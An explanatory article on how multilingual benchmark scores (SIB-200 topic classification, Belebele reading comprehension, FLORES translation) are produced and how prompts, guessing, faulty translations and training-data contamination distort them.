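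XLM-R scored near 25% in these languages, about what it would get by always choosing science/technology. The sentences themselves were not the problem, because a classifier using word counts scored 56% in Santali and 70% in Nko. XLM-R's tokeniser does not cover the Nko script. When Adelani and colleagues added Nko tokens to the vocabulary of a related model and trained it further, that model's score rose from 22.0% to 40.5%.

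Unusable replies can also make a stronger model look worse than a weaker one. GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4 in Mizo (49% to 36%) and Kabiyè (24% to 9%), possibly because GPT-4 declined to answer more often, while GPT-3.5 guessed and was sometimes right. Papers would be easier to interpret if they reported, alongside accuracy, the share of replies without a valid label.

GPT-3.5's errors on Odia text in Belebele, by contrast, were probably technical, since it scored 56% in Odia on SIB-200.

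### How prompts and examples change the score

Ojo and colleagues tried five prompts for topic classification and reported both the best result and the average. Their figures combine SIB-200 with MasakhaNEWS, a set of labelled news articles in African languages. GPT-4o scored 74.8 with the best prompt and 73.3 on average. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, scored 46.7 and 37.5. LLaMaX 8B, a version of Llama 3 with extra multilingual training, scored 49.8 and 23.5. The choice of prompt matters much more for weak models, so reporting only the best result raises their scores the most.

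Examples in the prompt show the model both the expected format and the annotators' choices. On the same combined data, five examples raised Google's Gemma 2 27B from 57.3 to 62.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 74.5 to 77.3, but GPT-4o only from 72.5 to 72.9. Examples can also lower scores, as they did for Llama 4 Maverick in Ovcharov's tests.

Papers that test the same model can differ in several of these ways at once. One example is Llama 3.1 8B, which researchers often adapt to new languages. *Rethinking Multilingual Continual Pretraining* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gave it three examples and ranked the seven labels by the probability the model assigned them. *AfriqueLLM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave it five examples. Both used the base version, which is trained only to continue text, while Ojo and colleagues used the instruct version, which is further trained to follow instructions.

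| Source | Version and prompt | Languages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ojo and colleagues | Instruct, average of five prompts | African languages, two datasets | 37.5 |
| Ojo and colleagues | Instruct, best of five prompts | African languages, two datasets | 46.7 |
| *Rethinking Multilingual Continual Pretraining* | Base, three examples | Low-resource group | 56.9 |
| *Rethinking Multilingual Continual Pretraining* | Base, three examples | High-resource group | 76.6 |
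| Yu and colleagues | Base, five examples | Average of 26 languages | 59.6 |
| Yu and colleagues | Base, five examples | English | 80.8 |

The low-resource scores range from 37.5 to 59.6, a 22-point difference for what most readers would call one model. The prompt and the examples don't account for the whole difference, because the languages also differ. The low-resource group in *Rethinking Multilingual Continual Pretraining* includes Khmer and Kyrgyz as well as Zulu and Wolof. If a paper reports an improvement over Llama 3.1 8B, its baseline should come from its own run of the original model with the same prompt, not from another paper.

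### Results by region

Beyene, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *mSTEB*, tested several models in the same way in all 205 languages. mSTEB combines existing tests of text and speech. The text part covers topic classification on SIB-200, reading comprehension on Belebele, translation on FLORES-200, language identification, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. For SIB-200, Beyene and colleagues used a single English prompt, chosen because it had worked best in AfroBench. It names the language of the sentence, lists the seven topics, and asks for the category and nothing else. They gave no examples and ran each test once. These are the accuracies by region:

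| Region | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 59.9 | 69.6 | 74.9 |
| Americas and Oceania | 69.5 | 80.5 | 82.9 |
| Southeast Asia | 75.8 | 80.9 | 84.5 |
| South Asia | 81.5 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| East Asia | 85.0 | 87.2 | 86.7 |
| West and Central Asia | 85.3 | 86.8 | 87.7 |
| Eastern Europe | 85.0 | 87.5 | 88.0 |
| Rest of Europe | 85.1 | 87.5 | 88.2 |
| Average over all languages | 75.8 | 80.6 | 83.5 |

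In Europe and in East, West and Central Asia, all three models score between 85% and 88%, about what such models get in English. Most of the remaining errors there may be due more to the labels than to the languages. Africa is the clear exception, and the models also differ most there, with a 15-point gap between Gemma and Gemini.

The result for the Americas and Oceania is less encouraging than it looks. SIB-200 has only nine languages from this region, and three are creoles with largely European vocabulary (Haitian Creole, Papiamento and Tok Pisin). mSTEB's test of whether one sentence follows from another includes more indigenous languages of the Americas. Gemini scored only 46.8% on that test in this region, where random guessing would give about 33%.

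GPT-4 averaged 52.6% over the same 205 languages in 2023, and GPT-4o later averaged 80.6%. Part of that gain must come from better models, but the question in the new prompt is also much clearer. On this task, the language models did about as well as an encoder that Beyene and colleagues fine-tuned on English SIB-200 sentences and then applied to the other languages.

### Newer models

The extended AfroBench comparison has separate SIB-200 results for English and for 14 African languages:

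| Model | English | Average of 14 African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 86.3 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.3 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 87.3 | 74.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.8 | 80.6 |
| GPT-4o | 89.2 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86.8 | 84.9 |

The models' English scores are close, but the African average doubles from the first row to the last. Gemini 2.0 Flash's African average is within 2 points of its English score. But these 14 languages, which include Swahili, Hausa and Amharic, have more text available than most African languages. The same model scored 10 points lower on mSTEB's longer list of African languages, with a prompt taken from AfroBench. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both date from early 2025, so current models have probably narrowed the gap further. SIB-200 scores in the better-resourced languages have little room left to rise.

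*Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (August 2026) tested recent open models. They generally did well, and the lowest score was Mistral's Ministral-3 in Amharic. The paper's scores are not comparable with those above because they are macro-F1 on the 701 training sentences. The paper also measured how closely a model's internal representation of a sentence matches its representation of the English translation. Languages with a closer match tended to have higher SIB-200 scores, with moderate to strong correlations. The prompts and labels were in English, so a model that represents an Amharic sentence much like its English translation can probably choose the label much as it would for English.

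## What does a Belebele reading comprehension score measure?

A Belebele score is the percentage of 900 multiple-choice questions about short passages that a model answers correctly. To do well, the model has to find facts in a passage, recognise them when they are reworded, and connect neighbouring sentences. It needs little reasoning beyond that, because Bandarkar and colleagues avoided questions that call for common sense or long chains of inference.

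### What one passage requires

In the insect passage, the answer to the question about folded wings is in a sentence that begins "This gives them a wider range of small places to hide". A reader has to see that "this" refers to the folding described in the previous sentence, and that "small places to hide" means the same as the option "hiding spaces".

The other question is about what the passage does not connect with flight. The options "reproduction", "food gathering" and "efficiency" all match one phrase in the passage, about finding food and mates more efficiently. If a model misses the word "not", these three wrong options all look correct.

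Naming the topic of this passage takes much less understanding, since recognizing the words for insects and wings is enough. *Kakugo* (2026), a study of small models for low-resource languages, reports Lao scores on both tests. Before any extra training, its model scored 63.2% on SIB-200, where chance is about 14%, but only 30.9% on Belebele, where chance is 25%. The model could usually tell what a Lao sentence was about but could rarely answer a question about a Lao passage.

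### Can a model answer without reading?

Multiple-choice tests often contain accidental clues. The right answer may be the longest option, for example, or the only one that repeats words from the passage. Bandarkar and colleagues told annotators that if they copied a right answer word for word from the passage, they should copy some wrong ones too. A program then compared runs of one to four words across the passage, question and options. It checked whether right answers were longer or shorter than wrong ones, overlapped more with the passage or question, or resembled the other options more. In the final round, these checks removed about 20% of the questions.

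Among the 900 that remained, right and wrong answers did not differ significantly on these features. Bandarkar and colleagues also trained a simple classifier that used only which words occurred, not their order. It reached 28% at best, just above chance, while the same approach reached 44% on MCTest, an older English reading test.

These checks are good at finding clues in the wording, but they cannot detect what a model has already learned. Someone who has watched a beetle crawl under bark might choose "hiding spaces" without seeing the passage, and so might a language model trained on a lot of text about insects.

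Evidence from another test suggests this is a real concern. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave models only the answer options from a set of legal questions in Ukrainian. GPT-5.6's accuracy with the options alone was about 54% of its accuracy with the complete questions, while another model stayed at chance. Rewording the prompt made little difference. Legal options may contain more clues to the correct answer than Belebele's do, so the 54% figure can't be applied to Belebele. But a filter that worked against a word-counting classifier in 2023 may not work against a current model. Running Belebele with the passages removed would be an easy way to check, and the resulting score would be a better baseline than 25%.

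### Chance, human readers and the correction for guessing

Four of Belebele's authors each answered about 30 randomly chosen English questions and averaged 97.6%. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval for the full set runs from 93.1% to 99.5%. The four also knew what kind of questions to expect. Bandarkar and colleagues measured human accuracy only in English, though they state that fluent readers can answer the questions in every language. If a model scores 75% in Tigrinya, there is no human score in that language to compare it with.

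At the bottom of the scale, a model that guesses gets a quarter of the questions right. The usual correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the four options at random. If it knows a share *k* of the answers, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Solving for *k* gives:

*k* = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

| Accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|
| 25% (chance) | 0% |
| 35% | 13% |
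| 60% | 47% |
| 90% | 87% |
| 97.6% (the four authors) | 97% |

Correcting for guessing changes low scores the most. A score of 60% is less than twice as high as 35%, but after the correction it is three and a half times as high.

Real models don't fit the assumption exactly. A model that always rules out two options and guesses between the others scores 50%, or 33% after correction, without being sure of a single answer. In *SEABED* (2026), a test of audio understanding for Southeast Asian languages, cutting the options from ten to four raised the strongest model's score by 9.9 points and weaker models' by up to 18.5. Random guessing alone could add at most 15 points, because chance rises from 10% to 25%. On one task, OpenAI's GPT-Audio went from 28.2% to 56.5%, though the guessing formula predicts only 40%. With fewer options, a vague idea of the answer is more often enough. Belebele always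 has four, so even a corrected score probably overstates how often a weak model understood the passage well enough to answer without seeing the options.

### Results in 2023 and since

Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, scored 90.9% in English in 2023 but averaged 48.0% over all 122 language variants and reached 50% in fewer than two-fifths of them. XLM-V, a multilingual encoder with 1.2 billion parameters, scored 76.2% in English but averaged 55.6% and reached 50% in about 70% of the variants. Nearly 90% of Llama 2's training text was in English, while XLM-V's developers had given smaller languages more weight.

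This table sets those results beside two newer small models that Yu and colleagues tested in 2026.

| Language | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | XLM-V | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90.9 | 87.7 | 76.2 | 87.6 | 78.6 |
| Afrikaans | 75.9 | 78.3 | 69.3 | 78.0 | 73.6 |
| Swahili | 39.6 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 53.2 | 63.8 |
| Amharic | 27.5 | 28.7 | 53.1 | 35.6 | 52.7 |
| Tigrinya | 24.5 | 28.4 | 33.3 | 31.4 | 35.3 |
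| Wolof | 27.6 | 29.0 | 36.8 | 29.6 | 28.1 |

The test settings differ between models. XLM-V was first trained on 67,500 English reading questions, GPT-3.5's prompt had no examples, and the other models' prompts had five. XLM-V's advantage in Amharic is too large for the extra training to explain, since the same training left it well behind in English. It is still ahead of both newer models in Wolof.

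Small models can also get very different scores in the same language. In Pashto, *PashtoCorp* (2026) measured 37.9% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 64.6% for Gemma 3n, a model of similar size, and attributes the gap to Gemma's wider range of training languages. Small models score much higher in European languages. The 7-billion-parameter *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) averaged 78.0% across 28 of them.

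For larger models, the mSTEB comparison by Beyene and colleagues covers all 122 variants with a single English prompt and no examples. These are the accuracies by region:

| Region | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 60.6 | 70.2 | 77.0 |
| Americas and Oceania | 62.3 | 78.2 | 80.7 |
| Southeast Asia | 75.5 | 76.3 | 81.7 |
| South Asia | 78.6 | 83.0 | 84.7 |
| West and Central Asia | 83.3 | 87.0 | 87.5 |
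| East Asia | 87.7 | 90.2 | 85.9 |
| Eastern Europe | 89.2 | 92.8 | 86.2 |
| Rest of Europe | 90.3 | 92.6 | 87.2 |
| Average over all variants | 77.5 | 82.3 | 83.4 |

All three models beat a version of XLM-V fine-tuned on machine-translated questions by more than 17 points on average, so small encoders no longer lead as they did in 2023. GPT-4o's scores in Europe are within about five points of the human figure for English. Scores in Africa are furthest from that level and vary widely between languages. In a subset of the data, Gemini scored 73.4% on the Atlantic-Congo languages, a family that includes Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu, and 58.0% on Luo, the only Nilotic language in Belebele. The Luo score is 44% after correction for guessing. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are now well behind the leading models, so the best current scores in African languages are probably higher.

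Gemini's Belebele scores on European languages are suspiciously low. It averaged 73.5% on the Uralic languages, which in Belebele are Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian, but 88.1% on the same family in SIB-200. Taken at face value, the Belebele scores would mean that Gemini reads Luganda or Zulu about as well as Finnish, which is hard to believe. The low scores more likely come from replies that could not be parsed, because the Belebele prompt, unlike the SIB-200 one, did not tell the model to return only its answer.

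The same problem probably affects the reading comprehension results in the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), which compares English with 14 African languages. In English, Llama 4 scored 25.0%, exactly what random guessing would be expected to score, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.0%, while the much smaller Gemma 2 9B scored 93.7%. When a capable model has a poor English score, its scores in other languages are not good evidence of how well it reads them.

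### What happens when the test is translated into English?

A low score in Khmer could mean that the model cannot read Khmer or that it cannot work out the answers in any language. Bandarkar and colleagues separated these two explanations with translate-test. They machine-translated the passages, questions and options from 91 languages into English and tested the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on the translations. Its average score rose from 44.1% in the 91 languages to 57.1% in English.

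| Language | In the language | Translated into English |
|---|---|---|
| German | 69.4 | 65.7 |
| Hindi | 42.0 | 62.8 |
| Kannada | 21.9 | 62.0 |
| Khmer | 30.6 | 52.8 |
| Amharic | 28.9 | 50.4 |
| Yoruba | 30.1 | 37.7 |
| Nigerian Fulfulde | 29.8 | 29.4 |

The model scored 78.8% on the original English questions, so it could answer most of them when language was no obstacle. It scored 48 points lower in Khmer. Machine-translating the Khmer text into English recovered 22 of those points, so at least that much of the loss came from difficulty reading Khmer rather than weak reasoning. The cause of the other 26-point loss is less clear. The translation may have lost information, or the Khmer text may have differed from the English to begin with.

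Translation into English clearly helped in 68 languages, while only German and Italian did clearly better untranslated. The Fulfulde result probably reflects a translation system too weak to produce usable English, so it doesn't show that the model reasons badly about Fulfulde passages. The method can show that reading is the problem only where a decent translation system exists, which excludes some of the languages where the question matters most.

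The model's average score fell from 44.9% to 38.7% when Bandarkar and colleagues machine-translated the instructions, which were normally in English, into the language of the passage. The language of the instructions was therefore not the main obstacle.

Translating questions into English can lower a model's score if it already reads the original language fairly well. In *Gained in Translation* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did worse on Belebele after translation into English, dropping from 74.3% to 37.7% in one language. Translation adds its own errors, and a model that could already read the original gains little from it.

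### Is Belebele equally hard in every language?

Bandarkar and colleagues warn in their discussion of limitations that translationese may make Belebele scores in other languages not directly comparable with English scores. This warning is easier to defend than their claim that Belebele is an equivalent challenge in all its languages.

Even the printed sample differs between languages. In Tigrinya, the wrong option "flight speed" appears to have become the speed of fleeing, not flying, which makes it more tempting because the passage is partly about hiding from predators. The English passage and one of its options share the word "mates", but the Tigrinya passage uses a word for "friend" and the option uses a word for "partner". In the Khmer sample, the second question asks about the damage that a former Australian government expected from ratifying Kyoto, presumably the climate agreement,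 but the four options below it still belong to a question about insects. This mix-up may be only in the illustration, but if it were also in the dataset, no Khmer reader could answer the question.

Educational testers have studied this problem, which they call differential item functioning, for decades. It occurs when a question is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) cites research that traced it in translated aptitude tests to changes in linguistic difficulty, question format and cultural familiarity.

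Scores from models alone cannot fully settle whether a translated test is harder. Item response theory, the standard mathematics for this kind of testing, treats the chance of a right answer as depending on the test-taker's ability θ minus the question's difficulty *b*. In the simplest version:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

With an ability of 2 and a difficulty of 0, the model answers 88% of such questions correctly. If clumsy translation raises the difficulty of every Khmer question to 1, the expected score falls to 73%. It would also fall to 73% if the questions were unchanged and the model's ability in Khmer were 1 instead of 2. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of cultural knowledge in language models, resolves this ambiguity by assuming that a question is equally difficult in every language, so that all remaining differences count as ability. Most comparisons of Belebele scores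 rely on the same unstated assumption. Testing it would require people who read both languages equally well, or at least fluent readers of each.

GPT-4o averages almost 93% across European languages, so few of the questions in those languages can be unanswerable. The same conclusion does not follow for Luo, where a low score could come from the model, the translation or both.

The translate-test results also suggest that translation itself lowers scores. Llama 2 scored 78.8% on the original English, but no higher than 71.2% on text translated back into English from any other language. Even from French, for which machine translation is very good, it scored only 70.6%. Some of this loss may come from the human translation and some from the machine translation. The model may also have done better on the original English because that wording was in its training data.

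It is hard to find faulty translations by comparing a small model's answers to the same question in different languages. In *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), Gemma 3 4B answered 112 questions correctly in Swedish but wrongly in Norwegian. Bad translation is unlikely to explain most of these cases, because the two languages are very close and small models often change their answers when the wording changes slightly.

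Belebele scores may also depend on what the passages are about, because all of them were written for English-speaking readers and models learn much of what they know from English text. A model may therefore follow a Swahili passage about a subject familiar from English text more easily than one about a county election in Kenya. Belebele scores correlate well with scores on XNLI, an older test of whether one sentence follows from another (0.85 across 15 languages and three models). But XNLI's sentences are also translated from English, so the scores could agree even if both tests share the same bias.

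Tests written from local material are a better check, though few allow direct comparison between languages. *MultiWikiQA* (2025) avoids translated passages by using Wikipedia articles written in each of its more than 300 languages. However, a language model writes its questions. The passages also differ between languages, so a lower score may just mean harder articles.

Small models' weakness in Swahili is unlikely to be just a side effect of Belebele's translated questions, because it also appears on a test built from school curricula and textbooks. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) has 135 questions in Swahili for Kenya and 137 in English for the United Kingdom. They test knowledge of the language as taught in early grades, not reading comprehension. The leading models scored above 90% in both languages. Among models with fewer than 10 billion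 parameters, the best scored 91.7% in English and 51.9% in Swahili, and the runner-up scored 73.0% and 40.7%. On Belebele, Llama 3.1 8B has a similar gap, with 87.6% in English and 53.2% in Swahili.

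## Are the test sentences sound, and have models seen them in training?

Many FLORES translations contain errors, and a few languages have so many that their scores mean little. At least one well-known model was also trained on the test sentences. Faulty translations mostly lower scores and leaked test data raises them, by amounts that vary from language to language.

FLORES nevertheless has a good reputation. *XQ-MEval* (2026), a dataset for testing translation metrics, starts from FLORES+ on the grounds that several native speakers carefully validated its translations.

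### Fifty sentences in four languages

Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, had native speakers recheck FLORES+ translations in Asante Twi (Ghana), Japanese, Jinghpaw (northern Myanmar) and South Azerbaijani (mainly Iran). One person per language compared the first 50 dev sentences with the English, marked each error's type, and rated it minor, major or critical. A critical error makes the text unfit for use. The group stopped at 50 sentences because they were so technical that checking them took too long.

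| Language | Correct sentences (of 50) | Critical errors | Sentence-based score | Word-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76 | 83 |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 | 70 | 94 |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64 | 86 |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 | 40 | 71 |

FLORES had required a quality score of 90, but Goyal and colleagues never published the exact formula, so Taguchi and colleagues devised two of their own. The sentence-based score is

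100 × (3C + 2m + M) / 3N

where C is the number of correct sentences, m and M are the numbers with minor and major errors, and N is the total. Sentences with critical errors add nothing. The word-based score subtracts 1 point for each minor error, 5 for each major one and 10 for each critical one, relative to the number of words W:

100 × (1 − (minor + 5 × major + 10 × critical) / W)

The first formula is strict, since a score of 90 requires at least 70% of the sentences to be flawless, even if the rest have only minor errors. Twi scores below 90 on the first formula but well above 90 on the second. The other three languages score below 90 on both, and Jinghpaw scores lowest.

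The Jinghpaw reviewer found mistranslations in 22 sentences and missing information in 20. In one English sentence, police ask protesters to move back onto the pavement to balance the right to protest with the traffic building up. The Jinghpaw version mentions no police, protest or traffic. In the reviewer's back-translation, it ends "they informed them to organize the houses that blocked the way".

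The South Azerbaijani errors are mostly milder. Spelling was wrong in 29 of the 38 flawed sentences, and a recurring error was leaving out the invisible character that should separate a word from its ending. The reviewer's corrections took 64 edits per 100 words but 16 per 100 characters, because joining or splitting an ending changes whole words but few characters. Taguchi and colleagues acknowledge that writers of the language vary on this point.

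Each language had only one reviewer, so we don't know how far a second would have agreed. The 50 neighbouring sentences also come from only about 14 articles. The published counts contain an error too, since they list 34 Japanese sentences as correct and 25 as containing untranslated text, which adds up to 59 out of 50. A strict reviewer might explain some of the 22 Jinghpaw sentences marked as unnatural, but is unlikely to explain the translation that mentions houses instead of traffic.

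Some of the problems came from the English source sentences. The Jinghpaw reviewer knew of no accepted word for a tennis "net point", a football "goal" or a "pit stop", and the Japanese reviewer did not know what a "co-driver" was. Jinghpaw also has no native word for spring, because its speakers live in a region without four seasons.

### What a faulty reference does to a score

BLEU and chrF++ measure overlap with the reference, even when the reference is wrong. In the earlier example, a system wrote "your house" where the reference had "our house" and scored 59.7 BLEU. If the human translator had made that mistake instead, a correct translation would score 59.7, and a translation that repeated the mistake would score 100.

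When a model translates into English, the faulty text is the source. An accurate translation of the Jinghpaw protest sentence would mention houses and share few words with the English original. A model that ignored the odd wording and guessed that the sentence was about a protest would probably score higher.

A fault that lowers every system's score by about the same amount doesn't change the ranking. The ranking can be distorted when one system shares the reference's mistakes, for example because the translator used that system. Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, suspected this in Hausa. Few sentences matched Google Translate exactly, but several wrong word choices did. In one sentence, the name of the American organisation Planned Parenthood had become *Iyayen Tsararru*, a word-for-word rendering built on the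 Hausa for "parents" and "planned". The suspicion is hard to confirm because Google's system may have changed since the translators did their work, and they may have used another tool.

Learned metrics take the source as input as well as the reference, so in principle they could detect when the two disagree. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) tested this by planting errors in references for English into German, Chinese and Korean. Swapping a name in the reference for a different one raised XCOMET's score for the same translation in 27% of cases, and MetricX-24's in 23%. Replacing the whole reference with text in an unrelated language raised the scores in 12% and 14% of cases, respectively.

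Swapping names in the reference translations reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs in a ranking of nine translation systems. That is a large effect, but these were planted errors in well-resourced languages. The swaps also raised chrF scores by an average of 43 points, far more than a changed name could by itself, so the altered references probably differed in some other way too.

Kim and colleagues also compared how people rated human references and machine translations at WMT. The reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024. A translation can lose points for improving on the reference. But the 2024 pairs were all between large languages, and for Jinghpaw or Luo a competent human translation is presumably still better than most machine output.

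### How much did corrections change?

Abdulmumin and colleagues had native speakers review the public FLORES sentences in four languages and correct the ones that needed it.

| Language | Dev sentences corrected | Devtest sentences corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 63.4% | 6.9% |
| Zulu | 19.1% | 22.3% |
| Tsonga | not reported | 8.2% |
| Northern Sotho | 6.7% | 6.1% |

The difference between the two Hausa splits is strange, since the same translation process produced both. The reviewers made 40 edits per 100 words in the devtest sentences they changed, against 19 in dev. They may have corrected only the worst devtest sentences, in which case 6.9% is too low.

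Some corrections were small, such as restoring the hooked letters *ɓ* and *ɗ* in Hausa, while others fixed errors in meaning. A Northern Sotho sentence about a baby called Nadia, delivered by Caesarean section, had implied that Nadia was also the patient. The Zulu version had translated Whitehall, the London street, as a white wall.

Abdulmumin and colleagues compared the old sentences with the new ones but did not rescore any translation system, so the effect on scores can only be roughly estimated from the amount of editing. Multiplying the share of sentences changed by the edits per word in those sentences suggests that the corrections altered about 1% of the words in the Northern Sotho devtest, 2% in Tsonga, 3% in Hausa and 5% in Zulu. Changes that small are unlikely to change devtest scores much. In the Hausa dev split, about 12% of words changed, enough to make scores on the old and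 new versions hard to compare.

Two later revisions did include new scores, which moved in opposite directions. For *Correcting the Tamazight Portions of FLORES+ and OLDI Seed Datasets*, Oktem, Farhi and colleagues (2025) had linguists correct 36% of the sentences in Standard Moroccan Tamazight. Metric scores then rose consistently across several systems, including commercial language models. Dale and colleagues describe a revision of Norwegian Bokmål that changed two-thirds of the sentences and made the test harder for translation from English.

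The kind of error probably explains the difference. The Tamazight text had inconsistent spellings and malformed loanwords, which a good system would not reproduce, so correcting them brought the reference closer to its output. The Norwegian text had English-style phrasing and word-for-word translations. Machine translation often has the same flaws, so matching them had raised systems' scores.

Neither result shows that the ranking of systems changed. But a paper that compares a new model's score on the corrected Tamazight text with an older model's published score on the original text will overstate the improvement.

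A few FLORES problems affect a whole language. Abdulmumin and colleagues list complaints that users posted on the dataset's public page. Users said that the Cantonese version was really Mandarin in traditional characters, and that the Mesopotamian, Ta'izzi-Adeni, Najdi and Moroccan Arabic versions were too close to Standard Arabic. If the Cantonese reference is really Mandarin, a system that writes real Cantonese scores lower than one that writes Mandarin.

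### The same faults in SIB-200 and Belebele

SIB-200 and Belebele reuse the FLORES translations, including their errors. SIB-200 is less sensitive to them than Belebele, because a clumsy translation of a sentence about a football match usually still contains enough football words to identify its topic. But if the annotators labelled the protest sentence "politics", a Jinghpaw reader who saw only people moving sideways and houses blocking the way would have little reason to choose that label.

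A Belebele question often depends on a single detail. If the translator left that detail out of the passage, even a fluent reader can't find the answer there. Taguchi and colleagues checked 50 sentences in Jinghpaw, one of Belebele's languages, and found information missing from 20 of them.

Corrections to FLORES+ do not automatically reach earlier copies of its text in other datasets. A dataset page on AlphaNeural describes a Norwegian version of Belebele that has since been updated with passages from the corrected FLORES+ text, which substantially reduces the number of language errors. No comparable scores on the old and new Norwegian passages are available to show how many questions the errors had affected.

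### Names, news and village stories

Even a perfect translation of FLORES would test only certain kinds of language. The sentences are full of names, which a system can often copy without understanding anything around them. To test how well copying alone would score, Taguchi and colleagues had GPT-4o pick out the names, places and dates in each English sentence and used only those as the "translation" for every FLORES+ language that uses Latin letters. They added the word "dummy" 50 times to the end of each one to avoid BLEU's penalty for short translations.

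The average score was 0.29 BLEU, which is close to zero on BLEU's scale of 0 to 100, though Taguchi and colleagues take it as a sign that the benchmark rewards copying. The padding lowered the score, because with two names and 50 dummy words, at most 2 of the 52 words can match. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much names help a real system, which translates them within sentences, where they form longer matches with other correct words.

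Their second experiment is more telling. They fine-tuned NLLB-200, Meta's translation model, on about 38,000 sentence pairs from recorded Jinghpaw folktales and accounts of local history, plus about 3,000 example sentences from a dictionary. They then tested it on unseen sentences from the same recordings, on 222 lines of dialogue from a Jinghpaw textbook, and on the FLORES+ devtest. These are BLEU scores for the version with 600 million parameters:

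| Direction and model | Stories | Dialogue | FLORES+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into English, original model | 2.3 | 17.4 | 12.8 |
| Into English, fine-tuned | 12.6 | 22.3 | 6.0 |
| Out of English, original model | 3.7 | 13.1 | 9.7 |
| Out of English, fine-tuned | 11.4 | 21.8 | 2.5 |

The training made the model far more useful for reading Jinghpaw stories, although someone who looked only at FLORES+ would conclude that it had ruined the model. The gain on stories is partly expected, because the training and test sentences come from the same collection. The dialogue result is better evidence, but one linguist compiled all three sources, so they may share spellings and habits of translation.

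The fall on FLORES+ probably has more than one cause. A model that trains on folktales for up to 20 passes can lose vocabulary it needs for news about politics or motor racing. When it translates from English into Jinghpaw, the faulty references may also lower its score. When it translates into English, the references are the original sentences, but the Jinghpaw source is faulty, and a model that has learned to translate Jinghpaw more literally may reproduce the mistakes more closely. Adding 121,000 sentence pairs from the web to the training data raised the FLORES+ score into English only from 6.0 to 6.9.

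### BOUQuET, a test that starts in seven other languages

*BOUQuET* (Andrews, Artetxe and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer test from Meta that avoids some of these problems. Linguists wrote 250 sentences in each of seven languages (Mandarin, German, French, Hindi, Indonesian, Russian and Spanish), 1,750 in all, and translated their own sentences into English. They had to invent the sentences instead of copying them from the web. The sentences form short paragraphs and cover eight kinds of text, including conversation, fiction, instructions and social media posts. Each comes with notes on its context and level of formality, so that a translator knows, for example, whether the speakers are equals.

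Someone translating into another language can start from whichever of these versions suits them best. For example, people who speak both Guarani and Spanish are much easier to find than people who speak Guarani and English. *Omnilingual MT* reports that, in the later expansion, translation companies relying only on English delivered lower quality, raised costs and failed to complete much of the work, while French, Indonesian, Swahili and Spanish were easier starting points.

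BOUQuET seems to be easier to translate than older tests, which helps volunteers who are not professional translators, but it may be harder to score. When Andrews and colleagues compared three systems on it, Llama came last on a reference-free version of COMET and first on MetricX. On an older test set, the two metrics had agreed on the order. BOUQuET's writers also had instructions to include some names, numbers, slang and emojis, so a system can still get some credit by copying from the source. The Guarani version of a Spanish sentence is also still a translation, so it may read stiffly.

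The sentences were new, so no model could have been trained on them before their release, and Andrews and colleagues planned to keep 522 of them hidden at first. The public ones can end up in training data like any other public text.

### How Bloomz memorised FLORES

Bloomz's developers fine-tuned it on a large collection of tasks in many languages. Their documentation lists FLORES in that collection, but not which translation directions they used. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of training on FLORES by comparing the 7-billion-parameter Bloomz with Llama 3.1 8B, whose developers have not reported training on it. They had both models translate the 997 dev sentences in every direction between 15 languages.

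Bloomz scored between 40 and 90 BLEU into eight of the languages, including English, Tamil, Malayalam and Odia. Llama reached 30 to 40 only in a few directions, mostly between large languages. To check whether Bloomz was simply a very good translator, Tan and colleagues also tested it on two other collections of Indian text. These are its BLEU scores from English:

| Into | FLORES dev | PMIndia | Mann ki Baat |
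|---|---|---|---|
| Malayalam | 75.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Odia | 69.2 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Tamil | 87.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

A model that can translate does not drop from 88 to below 1 when the text changes. It had memorised the Tamil sentences.

Because FLORES contains the same sentences in every language, contamination can spread to translation directions that were never in the training data. A model can memorise the target sentences and pick one from a few cues, such as a name or a number, as happened when Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 on repeated English sentences. If a model has trained on English to Tamil and is later given the Vietnamese version of a sentence to translate into Tamil, the same name and number may be enough for it to produce the memorised Tamil sentence.

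The results fit this explanation. Bloomz had no training in Ewe or Maori, yet it scored above 10 BLEU translating from them into a few languages, better than Llama. It scored about zero translating into either of them, or into Bambara, Fon or Kikuyu. A language could therefore benefit as a source even if the model could not translate into it.

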